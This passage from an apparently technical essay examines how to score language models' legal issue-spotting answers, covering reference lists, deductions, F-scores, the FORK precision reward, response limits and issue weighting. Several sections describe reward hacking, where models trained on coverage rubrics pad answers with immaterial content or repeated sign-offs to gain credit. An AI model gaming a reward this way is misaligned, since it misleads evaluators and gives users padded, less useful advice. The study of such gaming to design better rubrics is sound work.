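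Wang and colleagues also showed models one issue at a time and asked whether it was relevant. GPT-4o was right 71% of the time. Calling every issue relevant would have been right about 69% of the time, if the issues taken from the judgments also count as relevant. The researchers then had a small model answer about 2,500 yes-or-no questions about each issue, such as whether it falls within the court's jurisdiction, and trained a linear classifier on the answers. The classifier's F1, averaged over relevant and irrelevant issues, was about 80%, compared with 58% for GPT-4o. The classifier learned from expert labels on the same kind of case, so it may not work as well in other areas of law.

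The GPT-4o version in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) tested later models on Indian law exams and found that they still included irrelevant content and struggled to prioritize. In Xie and colleagues' tests, published in September 2026, Gemini-3-Flash scored an F1 of 0.701 against the experts' lists, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.542. Giving GPT-5.2 up to five common issues from similar disputes raised its score to 0.634, while adding definitions and reasoning instructions lowered it to 0.475. These scores can't be compared with the 62%, because F1 also falls when a model misses an issue, but they do suggest that experts should review a model's list before it serves as the reference.

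### Defensible alternatives and issues that disappear

Even experts who agree on every issue may have only one way of solving the problem in mind. German examination law protects candidates who solve it another way. Nagl explains that under this *Antwortspielraum* (answer latitude), an examiner must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and argued consistently with weighty reasons. The examiner may still give fewer points for a weak argument.

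A defensible conclusion on one issue can mean that another issue never arises. In Nagl's example, question B arises only if the answer to question A is yes. A candidate who defensibly answers no has no reason to discuss B, unless the task asks for an auxiliary opinion on the remaining questions. If A is worth four points and B six, scoring this candidate out of ten penalizes a legitimate answer, while scoring out of four allows full marks for less work. Nagl concludes that the examiner has to set a rule for the total, and that the rubric must record why an issue is absent.

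The same thing can happen in the supplier's case. A writer might defensibly conclude that the customer's set-off claim cancels the entire debt, leaving no balance to earn interest. If the writer leaves out interest but covers the other four issues, unweighted coverage is 0.80 when interest stays on the list and 1.00 when the evaluator removes it. The time limit should stay on the list either way, because a court might reject the set-off claim, and by then it would be too late to sue. Advice to a client is often more like an exam that asks for the auxiliary opinion, because the client needs to know what happens if the lawyer's first conclusion is wrong.

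German examiners are not allowed to count the same error twice, so if a later step is wrong only because of an earlier decision, they judge whether it follows from that decision. A reference list can apply this principle by noting which issues depend on others. An answer that wrongly dismisses one issue then doesn't automatically lose the points for the issues that depend on it.

Leaving these decisions to the judge would be risky. According to Nagl, BenGER's LLM judge disagreed with human graders most on presentation and on results that candidates reached by a different route from the reference solution. Nagl also found no study that deliberately tested an automatic legal grader with alternative solutions or follow-on errors. The experts should therefore write down the alternatives they can foresee, and a person should look at answers that use an unexpected approach.

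### Repairing the list after reading the answers

Some answers will raise valid issues that none of the experts thought of. Suppose the supplier's contract also has a clause about which court must hear any dispute, and all the experts overlooked it. With nine days left, filing in the wrong court could be disastrous. If Complete adds this sixth issue, its coverage stays at 1.00, but its precision falls from 1.00 to 5/6, or 0.83, even though the answer has improved. A scheme that deducts points for unlisted issues would penalize the answer for the experts' oversight.

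Once the experts add the clause, the longer version of Complete has a precision of 1.00 again. Coverage falls to 0.83 for the original five-issue version of Complete, from 0.60 to 0.50 for Focused, and from 0.80 to 0.67 for Missed. Comparing new scores with old ones would be unfair, so every answer needs a score from the same version of the list. For exams, Nagl similarly recommends that the examiner document the correction and regrade every script on the criteria that have changed.

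The experts should judge a new issue by the same standard as the original ones, without knowing which model raised it. Otherwise they may accept anything that sounds plausible, and a model could gain credit by padding its answer with enough possible issues. Reviewing new issues need not take long, because many answers will raise the same irrelevant ones. Once the experts have rejected duress on these facts, for example, they can apply that decision to every answer that raises it.

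The experts have to review answers from every model being compared. If they read only some models' answers, they will add valid issues that those models raised to the list, while similar discoveries by the other models will still count as padding. The same problem arises when someone tests a new model against an old list. Stronger models are more likely to notice issues the experts missed, so an old list may be most unfair to the best answers.

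## Deducting marks for irrelevant and immaterial issues

Once the experts have settled the reference list, an evaluator can penalize answers for raising issues that aren't on it. A *penalty criterion* subtracts points when an answer contains something unwanted. A precision term lowers the score as immaterial issues take up a larger share of the answer, and a list limit restricts how many issues the answer may raise. Any of these will lower the scores of the two exhaustive answers to the supplier. It is harder to avoid also penalizing Complete, or an answer that raises a valid issue the experts overlooked.

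### When does listing an issue pay?

Suppose a material issue earns *w* points and an immaterial one loses *c* points. If a writer thinks an issue has a probability *p* of being material, listing it changes the expected number of points by

$$p\,w - (1-p)\,c,$$

which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{c}{w+c}.$$

Under a plain coverage rubric, *c* is zero, so the break-even probability is also zero. With a deduction, the break-even probability depends on how much the issue would be worth.

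| Credit for the issue | Break-even, half-point deduction | Break-even, one-point deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

With a one-point deduction, a writer should list a minor issue only if it is more likely than not to be material, but should list a potentially decisive issue even if that chance is one in ten. This suits legal advice because lawyers have to warn clients of serious risks even when they are unlikely. The chance here is that the experts count the issue as material, not that someone wins on it. For example, the customer's set-off claim could be weak and still be almost certain to appear on the experts' list.

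Even a small deduction changes the incentive. Suppose again that each of the fifteen textbook issues has a 2% chance of being on the list. Mentioning an issue that would earn one point then lowers the expected score if the deduction is above about 0.02 points, or about 0.2 points for an issue that would earn ten.

An evaluator can also discourage padding by giving less credit for a bare mention. Suppose the time limit is worth ten points, and the rubric gives one for raising it and nine for working out the date. A writer who can only name the issue then expects to gain from listing it only if the probability that it earns credit is above 0.50, rather than 0.09.

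These incentives only work if the writer has been told the scoring rule or has learned it in training. Otherwise, a model will write the same answer with or without the deduction, and the deduction will only change how that answer ranks.

### What deductions do to the five answers

The table below uses the experts' weights as points, so a perfect answer earns 20, and subtracts a fixed amount for each immaterial issue.

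| Answer | No deduction | Half a point each | One point each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Complete | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exhaustive | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Exhaustive, sorted | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Missed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Complete loses no marks because every issue in it is on the list, and it stays ahead of Focused however large the deduction is. The deduction doesn't affect Missed either. Missed ranks below Focused only because the time limit carries half the weight.

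The size of the deduction decides whether Exhaustive beats Missed. Exhaustive wins with a deduction of half a point but loses with a deduction of one point. The order changes at two-thirds of a point, where fifteen deductions equal the marks for the time limit. A supplier who receives Exhaustive might still find the time limit in twelfth place, while one who receives Missed has no chance of finding it. An evaluator who thinks the first supplier is better off should therefore keep the deduction below two-thirds of a point, or deal with the missing time limit in some other way.

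Suppose Complete also raises an issue that the experts overlooked, the clause about which court must hear disputes. Its score falls to 0.95 with a one-point deduction and 0.975 with a half-point one. Both scores are still above Focused's, but the answer has lost points for good advice. The evaluator can avoid this by deducting points only for issues that the experts have considered and rejected.

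Deducting points for each immaterial issue requires the judge to find and count them all. A single criterion that deducts, say, three points if the answer contains irrelevant material is easier to write, but it deducts the same amount for one irrelevant issue as for fifteen. Exhaustive would score 0.85, and so would Complete if it mentioned duress in one line.

Alternatively, the experts can list the immaterial issues they expect to see, such as duress and mistake, and set a penalty for each. An answer then can't lose points for a valid issue the experts overlooked, but it also loses none for padding they didn't predict.

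### Penalty criteria in two legal benchmarks

The rubrics for BigLaw Bench penalize irrelevant material, the wrong length or tone, toxic content and hallucinations. Harvey explains that the human effort needed to correct errors can make otherwise complete work less useful. Padding can do the same, since a lawyer has to read immaterial issues before deleting them.

According to Harvey, general-purpose models' scores on this benchmark rose from about 60% at the time of GPT-4o to about 90% with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A score that combines credits and deductions can't show how much of that improvement came from leaving out irrelevant material. Deductions also depend on the grader. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4's deductions on 30 of these tasks cancelled out the extra points that better answers earned, while removing human graders' deductions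 changed little.

micro1's *LegalReasonBench* (2026) reports its penalties in more detail. Practising lawyers built its 50 legal matters, which contain 122 assignments, mostly memoranda. The rubrics have 1,883 positive criteria worth 23,882 points and 353 penalty criteria worth 6,237 points. An average assignment therefore has about fifteen things to include and three to avoid, and the average penalty (18 points) is larger than the average credit (13 points). Three LLM judges vote on every criterion, and the score for an assignment is

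$$\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{points earned} - \text{penalty points}}{\text{positive points available}}\right)\right).$$

For example, if an assignment has 200 positive points and a model earns 120 of them but incurs a 30-point penalty, it scores 0.45. Scores can't fall below zero, so once penalties cancel all the points an answer has earned, further errors don't lower its score.

In the original comparison of eight models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 scored just over 50%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 46.5%. Each of these three triggered about a quarter of the possible penalties. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.5% and triggered about an eighth. micro1 concludes that higher-scoring models trigger more penalties, but the pattern is inconsistent. In its own breakdown, Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only about 40% but triggered penalties about as often as the top three.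 The two models with the lowest penalty rates, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, also wrote the shortest answers.

The benchmark also gives some evidence on whether penalties cancel out the benefit of longer answers. To separate length from skill, micro1 compared answers that the same model wrote to the same assignment. On average, doubling the length went with a gain of about 3 percentage points, almost all from covering more of the rubric. The gain was 18 points for Gemini 4 Argon and 9 for Claude Fable 5.1, and both triggered fewer penalties when they wrote more. Scores fell by about 2 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 for GPT-6 Astra, because the extra text lost more in penalties than it earned in credit.

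These are correlations, and a model may write more on the attempts where it analyses the case better. But they suggest that the penalties do not simply lower scores for length, which is good for answers that are long because they are complete. Most models may also still score higher by writing more.

Most of the penalties are for errors, not immaterial issues. micro1 sorts its criteria by whether they concern spotting an issue, stating the rule, applying it or reaching a conclusion. Judging by its counts, only 21 of the 353 penalty criteria concern issues. In its example, models lost 30 points for using the wrong standard of review, which determines how closely an appeal court examines a trial judge's ruling. An answer that discussed duress accurately and at length would probably lose no points unless someone had written a penalty for discussing it.

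### Precision and the F-score

A precision term doesn't need a price for each immaterial issue. It combines precision with recall so that neither can replace the other. The usual formula is the F-score,

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, here weighted by importance. F1, the harmonic mean, sets β to 1. A larger β gives recall more influence.

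| Answer | Precision | Weighted recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Complete | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exhaustive | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Exhaustive, sorted | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Missed | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Complete, plus the overlooked court clause | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The harmonic mean matters because a simple average is easy to exploit by raising very few issues. An answer that raised only the supplier's right to interest would have perfect precision and a recall of 0.05. A simple average would give this almost useless advice 0.525, more than half marks, whereas F1 gives it 0.10.

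Adding an issue from the reference list can never lower F1, because recall rises and precision cannot fall. Complete's extra issues therefore don't reduce its score as long as the list is right. When the list omits a valid issue, F1 does worse than the deductions did. The version of Complete that raises the court clause scores 0.91, below Focused at 0.95, although it contains everything in Focused and three more valid issues. With a one-point deduction, that version still scored higher than Focused.

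F1 also ranks Missed well above Exhaustive. Setting β to 2 reverses the ranking, with 0.56 for Missed and 0.625 for Exhaustive, so choosing β has the same effect here as choosing between a large and a small deduction.

Unlike a fixed deduction, F1 has no single break-even probability for an issue of a given weight. Suppose a writer has covered the three issues in Focused and is deciding whether to add interest, which is worth one point out of twenty if it is on the list. If it is, adding it raises F1 from 0.947 to 0.974. If it isn't, F1 falls to 0.818. Adding interest therefore raises the expected F1 only if the writer is at least 83% sure that it is material.

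Few writers could be that sure about a borderline issue. Even Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed on only about 84% of issues. F1 may therefore discourage careful writers from including minor points that a client would want.

F1 gives concise writers a strong reason to stay concise, but it gives a writer who has already listed everything little reason to remove just one issue. If an answer contains the other nineteen issues from Exhaustive, adding interest raises the expected score as long as the probability that it is material is above about 20%, because one more immaterial issue hardly changes a precision that is already low. The first irrelevant issue in Complete would lower F1 by 0.09, while a sixteenth in Exhaustive would lower it by less than 0.02.

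### How the FORK reward measures precision

The most detailed test of a precision term comes from model training. Ryu, Kim and colleagues introduced the FORK reward in *Eat Your Precision* (October 2026) to prevent the kind of reward hacking that Mahmoud and colleagues had found. They trained the same small model on the same medical prompts as Mahmoud and colleagues. FORK scores a response in five steps.

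1. A language model splits the response into units of about one sentence, and discards greetings, headings and transitions.
2. An LLM judge matches each criterion to all the units that help to meet it. Each criterion has one credit, which its matching units share equally.
3. The judge sets a threshold for the response. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches the threshold.
4. Separately, the judge decides whether each unit is factually correct. A single error makes the whole unit incorrect.
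5. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. Recall is ordinary weighted coverage, and the reward is the F-score of the two.

If *K* units match criterion *j*, each of them gets 1/*K* of its credit, so the total for unit *i* is

$$c_i = \sum_{j} \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j},$$

where *m* is 1 if the unit helps to meet the criterion and 0 if not. Criteria that no unit matches contribute nothing.

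An answer to the supplier might have six sentences. Two are about the time limit, so each gets half a credit. One about acceptance gets a full credit, and one that covers both interest and legal costs gets two. The other two are about duress and get nothing. With a threshold of 0.5, four of the six sentences are necessary and precision is 0.67. If the sentence about acceptance misstates the law, precision falls to 0.50. Sharing the credit penalises repetition, because ten sentences that make the same point get only a tenth of a credit each.

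The medical results show how much the wording of the reward matters. GPT-5.4 measured recall and precision using the rubric, then compared each response with the untrained model's response without seeing the rubric.

| Reward used in training | Recall | Precision | Average length (characters) | Wins against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | n/a |
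| Coverage alone | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage plus two generic criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| F1, judge asked directly about each sentence | 33.8 | 47.7 | 4,312 | 44.0% |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The two generic criteria asked whether every part of the response was needed and whether every claim was correct. They hardly helped, probably because each was a single yes-or-no judgement on the whole response. A model that removes half its padding still fails such a criterion. The share of wins rose to 44.0% when Ryu and colleagues had the judge assess the same two qualities sentence by sentence and made the result part of an F-score. The shared credits brought it to 68.0%.

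Another version of the reward kept the coverage score but gave more weight to existing criteria for things a response should avoid. It won only 8.5% of comparisons, and its precision was 24.2, slightly lower than with coverage alone. These results come from medical rubrics and may not carry over to legal ones, but they suggest that increasing a few penalties written for other purposes may not stop padding.

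FORK's responses were longer than the untrained model's, so its precision did not come from very short answers. GPT-5.4 also rated them more complete than those of either the untrained model or the one trained on coverage alone. Recall was about three points lower than with coverage alone. Setting β to 1.25 recovered the lost recall, giving a recall of 35.8 and a precision of 49.0, but setting it to 2 reduced precision to 43.6 without improving recall further. Training on a simple average of precision and recall gave the lowest recall, 26.2, because the model could make up for missing content with higher precision.

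The improvement also carried over to HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where FORK won 74.1% of comparisons and coverage alone won 7.1%. The difference was smaller in science, where FORK won 61.5% and coverage alone won 38.6% on the test questions from the training dataset.

Part of the medical gain came from removing a kind of padding that would be unusual in a legal memo. In one example, the model trained on coverage answered a question about allergies and coughing, then repeatedly signed off and answered it again. FORK's shared credits are well suited to stopping this repetition, but that doesn't show they will make a model better at deciding whether duress matters.

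The judgement of necessity is also the least reliable part of the method. On 40 responses, Ryu and colleagues' training judge correlated at 0.70 with the majority verdicts of three frontier models on factual correctness, but at only 0.53 on necessity. No doctors took part in this check. In another test, the researchers deleted sentences from responses, starting with those that FORK had marked as unnecessary. Coverage barely fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. FORK can evidently find sentences that aren't needed to satisfy the rubric, but a reader may need some of them if the rubric is incomplete.

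### Counting issues instead of sentences

Ryu and colleagues tested FORK only in medicine and science. For issue-spotting, the issue is a more sensible unit than the sentence. The supplier's lawyer might need twelve sentences to explain when the year began, whether anything extended it and what the supplier must file. If one rubric criterion covers all this, each sentence gets a twelfth of a credit, and all of them may fall below the threshold. Counting by issue avoids penalizing careful analysis of a difficult point.

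When the units are issues, the judge lists the distinct issues in the answer and checks each one against the reference list. An issue counts towards precision if it is on the list and, where the evaluator requires it, the answer gets the law on that issue right. Recall does not change.

The judge has to merge entries that raise the same issue. A good memo often states its main conclusion at the top and explains it later, and this should count as one issue. Merging, like FORK's shared credits, also prevents an answer from raising its score by splitting one issue into several entries. If Exhaustive split the time limit into five entries and each counted as material, its precision would rise from 5/20 (0.25) to 9/24 (0.375) without any improvement in the advice.

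Counting by issue also has a weakness, since it misses padding within a material issue. Three pages on the history of limitation periods would count as one material issue and leave precision at 1.00. To catch this, an evaluator could also calculate precision by sentence and have a person review answers where the two figures differ widely.

The court clause remains a problem under either method. FORK gives credit only for content that helps meet a criterion, so it would count a correct and urgent sentence about the clause as unnecessary. In evaluation, the experts can review such issues and rescore the answers. Training involves far too many responses for that, so a model could learn to leave out valid points that are missing from the rubric.

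### Limits on how many issues an answer may list

Medical examiners faced the problem of thorough but poorly judged answers decades before it arose with language models. Their written tests of clinical decision-making used *patient management problems*, in which candidates worked through a patient's history, examination, tests and diagnosis. A single case could take 90 minutes. Farmer and Page (2005), in *A practical guide to assessing clinical decision-making skills using the key features approach*, report that the scoring often rewarded thorough data gathering over good decisions. Experienced doctors were expected to outscore junior ones but did not.

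In 1992 the Medical Council of Canada replaced these cases in its licensing exam with *key-feature questions*, which test only the few critical steps in a case. The Council's *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012) give the example of a patient with knee pain. If new doctors tend to miss the diagnosis of an infected joint, only that diagnosis earns points, so a candidate can't make up for missing it by listing other reasonable possibilities.

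Most of these questions also limit the number of responses. In one of Farmer and Page's examples, a woman has severe diarrhoea, a racing pulse and low blood pressure. The candidate may list up to three problems to focus on immediately. Dehydration earns the mark, but a candidate who lists four problems gets zero, even if dehydration is one of them.

The examiners chose limits over deductions for wrong answers. Farmer and Page explain that deductions do not make scores more reliable and may separate candidates by their willingness to take risks. The break-even rule shows how this could happen. Two candidates who both think an issue is 50% likely to be material may choose differently because one dislikes losing points more than the other. However, the scorecards in *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* do subtract points for inappropriate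 investigations.

Under a limit on the number of issues, wrong entries lose no marks, but each one takes a place that another issue could have had. To get the highest expected score, a writer should estimate *p* × *w* for every issue and list those with the highest values until the places run out. A limit therefore tests whether the writer can tell which issues matter most, and the writer's attitude to risk hardly affects the result.

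A limit on the number of answers has the weakness that spare places can be filled without penalty. In a sample question on the Medical Council of Canada's *Clinical decision-making* page, a candidate may order up to three tests for a girl with an overactive thyroid. One who selects the thyroid test and two unnecessary ones still gets the full point. The Council warns candidates against guessing up to the limit, because selecting something harmful to the patient scores zero. An immaterial legal issue is rarely harmful, so a model could fill its spare places with such issues at little risk of losing marks.

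A limit can also reveal how many issues the examiners expect. Some key-feature questions therefore have a hidden maximum, and the instructions are to select as many options as are appropriate. In *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases*, one such question concerns a pregnant woman with heavy bleeding. Ordering an ultrasound earns a point, while sensible steps such as a blood count and an intravenous line neither earn nor lose points. Selecting more than six options scores zero. Question writers are supposed to leave room for reasonable responses that aren't in the scoring key, which gives some protection to valid unlisted issues.

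Examiners also need rules for what counts as one response. Under the Medical Council of Canada's rules, a scan of the abdomen and pelvis counts as two responses, and "thyroid disease" earns no marks when the correct answer is hyperthyroidism. Legal evaluators would need similar rules, because otherwise "the customer's defences" could count as one response while covering acceptance, set-off and a dozen textbook issues.

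It is hard to tell how much the limits themselves improved these exams. The new format was more reliable, but it also fitted about 32 cases into the time previously needed for about ten, and reliability generally rises with the number of cases. The Council dropped key-feature questions from its main licensing exam in April 2025, leaving only multiple-choice questions. Candidates in its separate exam on treatment decisions still choose a set number of options, with no penalty for wrong ones, according to the Medical Council of Canada's *TDM Examination multiple-choice and short-menu questions*.

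Limiting words is a poor substitute for limiting issues, as the medical experiment with shorter responses suggested. micro1 told models to keep court briefs within 8,750 words and replies within 3,500, but did not enforce these limits or score compliance. When it removed the instruction, court filings became 19% longer and scores changed by less than a point.

Suppose an evaluator asks for up to five issues in the supplier's case and gives zero to any answer that lists more. Focused scores 0.90, Complete 1.00, Missed 0.50, and both exhaustive answers zero. But if Complete adds the court clause as a sixth issue, it also scores zero, even though its advice is better. With a limit of three, Complete scores zero even without the clause. A limit of seven would allow both versions of Complete, but it would also let other answers include a few immaterial issues without losing marks.

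Grading only the first five issues is less drastic. Exhaustive then scores 0.25, because only acceptance and interest are among its first five, while the sorted version scores 1.00. Complete keeps its 1.00 if the court clause comes last. The supplier has to file within nine days, so a writer might sensibly place the clause second, but then legal costs are no longer among the first five and the score falls to 0.95.

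Telling the model how many issues to list also changes what the test measures. A model that picks the right five issues when asked for five may still list twenty when a client asks for advice. The evaluator has to leave the limit out of the prompt to find out whether the model can judge when to stop.

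## Weighting issues by importance

An answer loses points for each immaterial issue it raises and earns points for each material issue according to that issue's weight. In the supplier's case, the experts gave ten points to the time limit, four each to acceptance and set-off, and one each to interest and legal costs.

| Answer | Equal weights | Experts' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.60 | 0.90 |
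| Complete | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exhaustive | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exhaustive, sorted | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Missed | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The weights rank Focused ahead of Missed, as the supplier would want. They don't discourage padding, because immaterial issues still carry no penalty. They may even encourage some guessing, since naming an issue that could turn out to be decisive now gains ten times as much as naming one that could turn out to be minor.

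### Points from a single expert

In the simplest method, one expert assigns points to each issue. According to Nagl, some German point schemes use absolute points for each step of the solution, while others give each item a percentage of the total. Percentages have an advantage because an expert who raises the weight of one issue has to lower the weight of another.

Experts find it hard to assign weights consistently when they can choose any number, because little distinguishes a six from an eight. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 500 legal and 600 finance tasks, experts first pick a level of importance for each criterion and then a number within that level's range. Critically important criteria get 8 to 10 points, important ones 4 to 7 and slightly important ones 1 to 3. Three matching levels with negative points cover unwanted content. Picking a level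 first should reduce noise, as the researchers intended, but they don't report a test of whether it does. Independent experts approved 93.9% of the criteria, but they judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, not whether it had the right weight.

Akyürek and colleagues took their scoring formula from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 48,562 criteria for 5,000 samples. The formula is weighted coverage minus penalties, averaged over all tasks, and the average can't fall below zero.

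### Tiers

With tiers, the expert only sorts the issues, and a fixed rule sets the points for each tier. In PLawBench's consultation tasks, where the model asks a client questions, Shi and colleagues give three points for a fact that decides the nature of the case, such as whether a loan contract has a particular person's signature. They give two points for a fact that substantially affects liability, compensation or the burden of proof, and one for a detail.

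The case analysis tasks set weights by type of content, with five points for each key fact or statute and ten for each step of reasoning. This rewards analysis over recitation, but it gives a decisive step the same weight as a minor one.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST, used a sharper division. From 2003 its question-answering track included broad questions such as "Who is Aaron Copland?". An assessor listed the facts, or *nuggets*, that answers might contain and marked each as vital, meaning that a good answer had to contain it, or merely okay. *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) explains that only vital nuggets counted towards recall. Okay nuggets earned nothing. But each nugget of either kind in an answer added 100 characters to the length allowed before a penalty, so an answer could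 include worthwhile extra facts without losing marks for the space they took.

The ratio between the tiers matters a great deal, so the table below applies different ones to the supplier's case. The complete answer and both exhaustive answers score 1.00 in every row because the TREC rows leave out the length penalty.

| Weighting | Focused | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Three tiers worth 3, 2 and 1 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
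| Experts' weights of 10, 4 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Vital only, with the time limit, acceptance and set-off vital | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Vital only, with just the time limit vital | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last row shows the weakness of counting only vital items. Missed scores zero, although its advice on acceptance and set-off has some value, and an answer that contained no law at all would also score zero. At TREC, one question about the F-16 fighter had a single vital nugget, that the first ones were built in 1974, so any answer without it scored zero. The median score was zero on 41 of the 64 questions in 2004 and 44 of the 75 in 2005, so the scores often couldn't separate a mediocre system from a useless one.

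### Combining several experts' judgements

People also disagree about what is vital. Lin and Demner-Fushman had nine more people classify the same nuggets, then rescored the competing systems with each person's labels. In 2005 the number of questions with a median score of zero ranged from 35 to 58, depending on whose labels they used. The systems' rankings changed less. Kendall's tau between each new ranking and the official one averaged between 0.88 and 0.92, where 1 means the rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated.

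The researchers then weighted each nugget by the number of people who had called it vital, divided by the highest such number for any nugget in that question. Rankings based on these pooled weights agreed better with the individual assessors' rankings, averaging 0.93 to 0.94. Most of the gain came from adding a second assessor, and further assessors made no statistically significant difference. TREC adopted pooled weights in 2006. In *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, Dang and Lin (2007) found that the weights made the evaluation more stable and better at telling systems apart, with only a little extra work for assessors.

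Counting votes on a legal issue shows how many experts think it matters, but not how much they think it matters. If every expert calls both the time limit and acceptance material, the two issues get the same weight. Averaging points avoids this, but one unusual opinion can move the result. Suppose two experts give the time limit ten points and a third, who thinks a court would not enforce the clause, gives it one. The mean is seven and the median is ten. The experts should discuss a disagreement like this before anyone averages their points.

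There seems to be no published figure for how closely lawyers agree on how to weight legal issues. The TREC results suggest that two raters are much better than one, but those results come from rankings averaged over dozens of questions. The score for a single memo could depend much more on who set the weights.

The 2024 TREC track for systems that search for documents and then write an answer went back to two tiers. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the track's main score as the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully supports. The score excludes okay nuggets and has no term for length, although answers could not exceed 400 words. Pooling judgements from several people is therefore not standard practice even at TREC.

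### Weights from a language model

Experts' time is expensive, so some evaluators ask a language model for the weights. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, compared ways of doing this on six sets of paired responses. They measured accuracy as how often the response labelled better in the dataset got the higher weighted score. Asking GPT-4.1 for all the weights at once raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on four of the sets and lowered it slightly on the other two.

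Their own method asks the model which of two criteria matters more and repeats this for every pair. The model sees each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it gives the same answer both times. Each preference becomes a fixed ratio *α* in a table, so that

$$a_{ij} = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if criterion } i \text{ matters more} \\ 1/\alpha & \text{if criterion } j \text{ matters more} \\ 1 & \text{if neither does.} \end{cases}$$

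The researchers calculate the weights as the table's principal eigenvector, which gives the numbers whose ratios best fit the whole table. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, for example if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the model reviews them. These weights raised accuracy over equal weights on all six sets, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers chose *α* separately for each set, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

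The method records which criterion matters more, but not how much more. With *α* set to 3, the supplier's time limit would get about 42% of the weight, acceptance and set-off about 21% each, and interest and costs about 9% each. Focused would score 0.83 and Missed 0.58. The ranking is right, but the time limit counts for less than five minor issues, while the experts valued it at ten.

Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may not know enough to judge importance in a specialized field such as healthcare, and suggest including comparisons specified by experts. The same approach could work in law, where a lawyer may find it easier to rank the deadline above interest than to give each a number. But a list of 20 issues has 190 pairs, so it would be sensible to have the lawyer compare only the difficult pairs.

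### When minor issues add up

A weighted sum still allows *compensation*, meaning that a response can make up for points lost on a major item by earning points on many small ones. In a simple example from Yang and colleagues, where all items have equal weight, a response that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

Unequal weights make compensation harder but don't rule it out. Suppose the supplier's facts raise twenty minor issues instead of two, each worth one point, and every answer except Focused covers all of them. The total is now 38 points. Missed earns 28 of them and scores 0.74, while Focused earns 18 and scores 0.47. The answer that loses the supplier's claim again scores higher, even though the time limit still has ten times the weight of any minor issue.

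The two answers differ only in that Focused includes the time limit and Missed includes the minor issues. Missed scores higher whenever the minor issues together are worth more than the time limit, which takes eleven minor issues with the experts' weights but only four with tiers worth 3, 2 and 1.

PRBench defines a criterion as critically important if a response that misses it would fail to address the question adequately. But its formula adds the points for these criteria to the points for all the others, so a response can miss one and still get a high score.

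Overlapping criteria let an answer earn credit for the same point several times, which is a less obvious way to make up for points lost elsewhere. An issue can also gain weight only because the experts wrote more criteria for it than for the others. The experts should therefore set a total weight for each issue first and then divide it among that issue's criteria.

### Limiting compensation within the sum

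One remedy is to cap the total points that minor issues can earn. If the twenty minor issues share two points, each is worth a tenth of a point, and the scores for Focused and Missed return to 0.90 and 0.50. Shi and colleagues use this kind of cap for legal documents, where formal presentation carries less than 10% of the weight. A cap still rewards legitimate completeness, because each additional minor issue earns something.

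Another option is to give diminishing credit within a tier. The first minor issue an answer covers might earn one point, the second half a point, the third a quarter, and so on, so minor issues can't earn more than two points in total. This favours a writer who picks out a few minor issues. Covering two of the twenty earns 1.5 points, compared with 0.2 when the two points are split equally among all twenty. However, the tenth minor issue is worth only about 0.002 points, so a writer gains almost nothing by being thorough.

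A gate is stricter because minor issues count only if the answer has dealt with the major ones. The table shows what each remedy does when there are twenty minor issues. In this example, the minor issues pass the gate if the answer mentions the time limit.

| Remedy | Focused | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Minor issues share two points | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Each further minor issue earns half as much | 0.90 | 0.50 |
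| Gate on the time limit | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Shared two points and gate | 0.90 | 0.40 |

A gate alone corrects the ranking but still gives Focused less than half marks for an answer that lacks only minor points. It also makes the score depend heavily on one verdict. If the judge wrongly decides that Complete has not raised the time limit, Complete falls from 1.00 to 0.21, compared with 0.74 without a gate. When the minor issues share two points, the same mistake lowers the score by 0.60 with a gate and 0.50 without one, so a gate is safer with a ceiling.

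PLawBench makes some points depend on the order of the analysis. In one of its copyright cases, the answer must first analyse whether the law protects an image at all and then whether the defendants infringed the copyright. Each step is worth ten points, but an answer that does them in the wrong order gets no points for either. The top models' reasoning scores were at least six to eight points lower on tasks that required a set order. Shi and colleagues conclude that ordered reasoning is harder, but the scoring rule could account for part of the drop.

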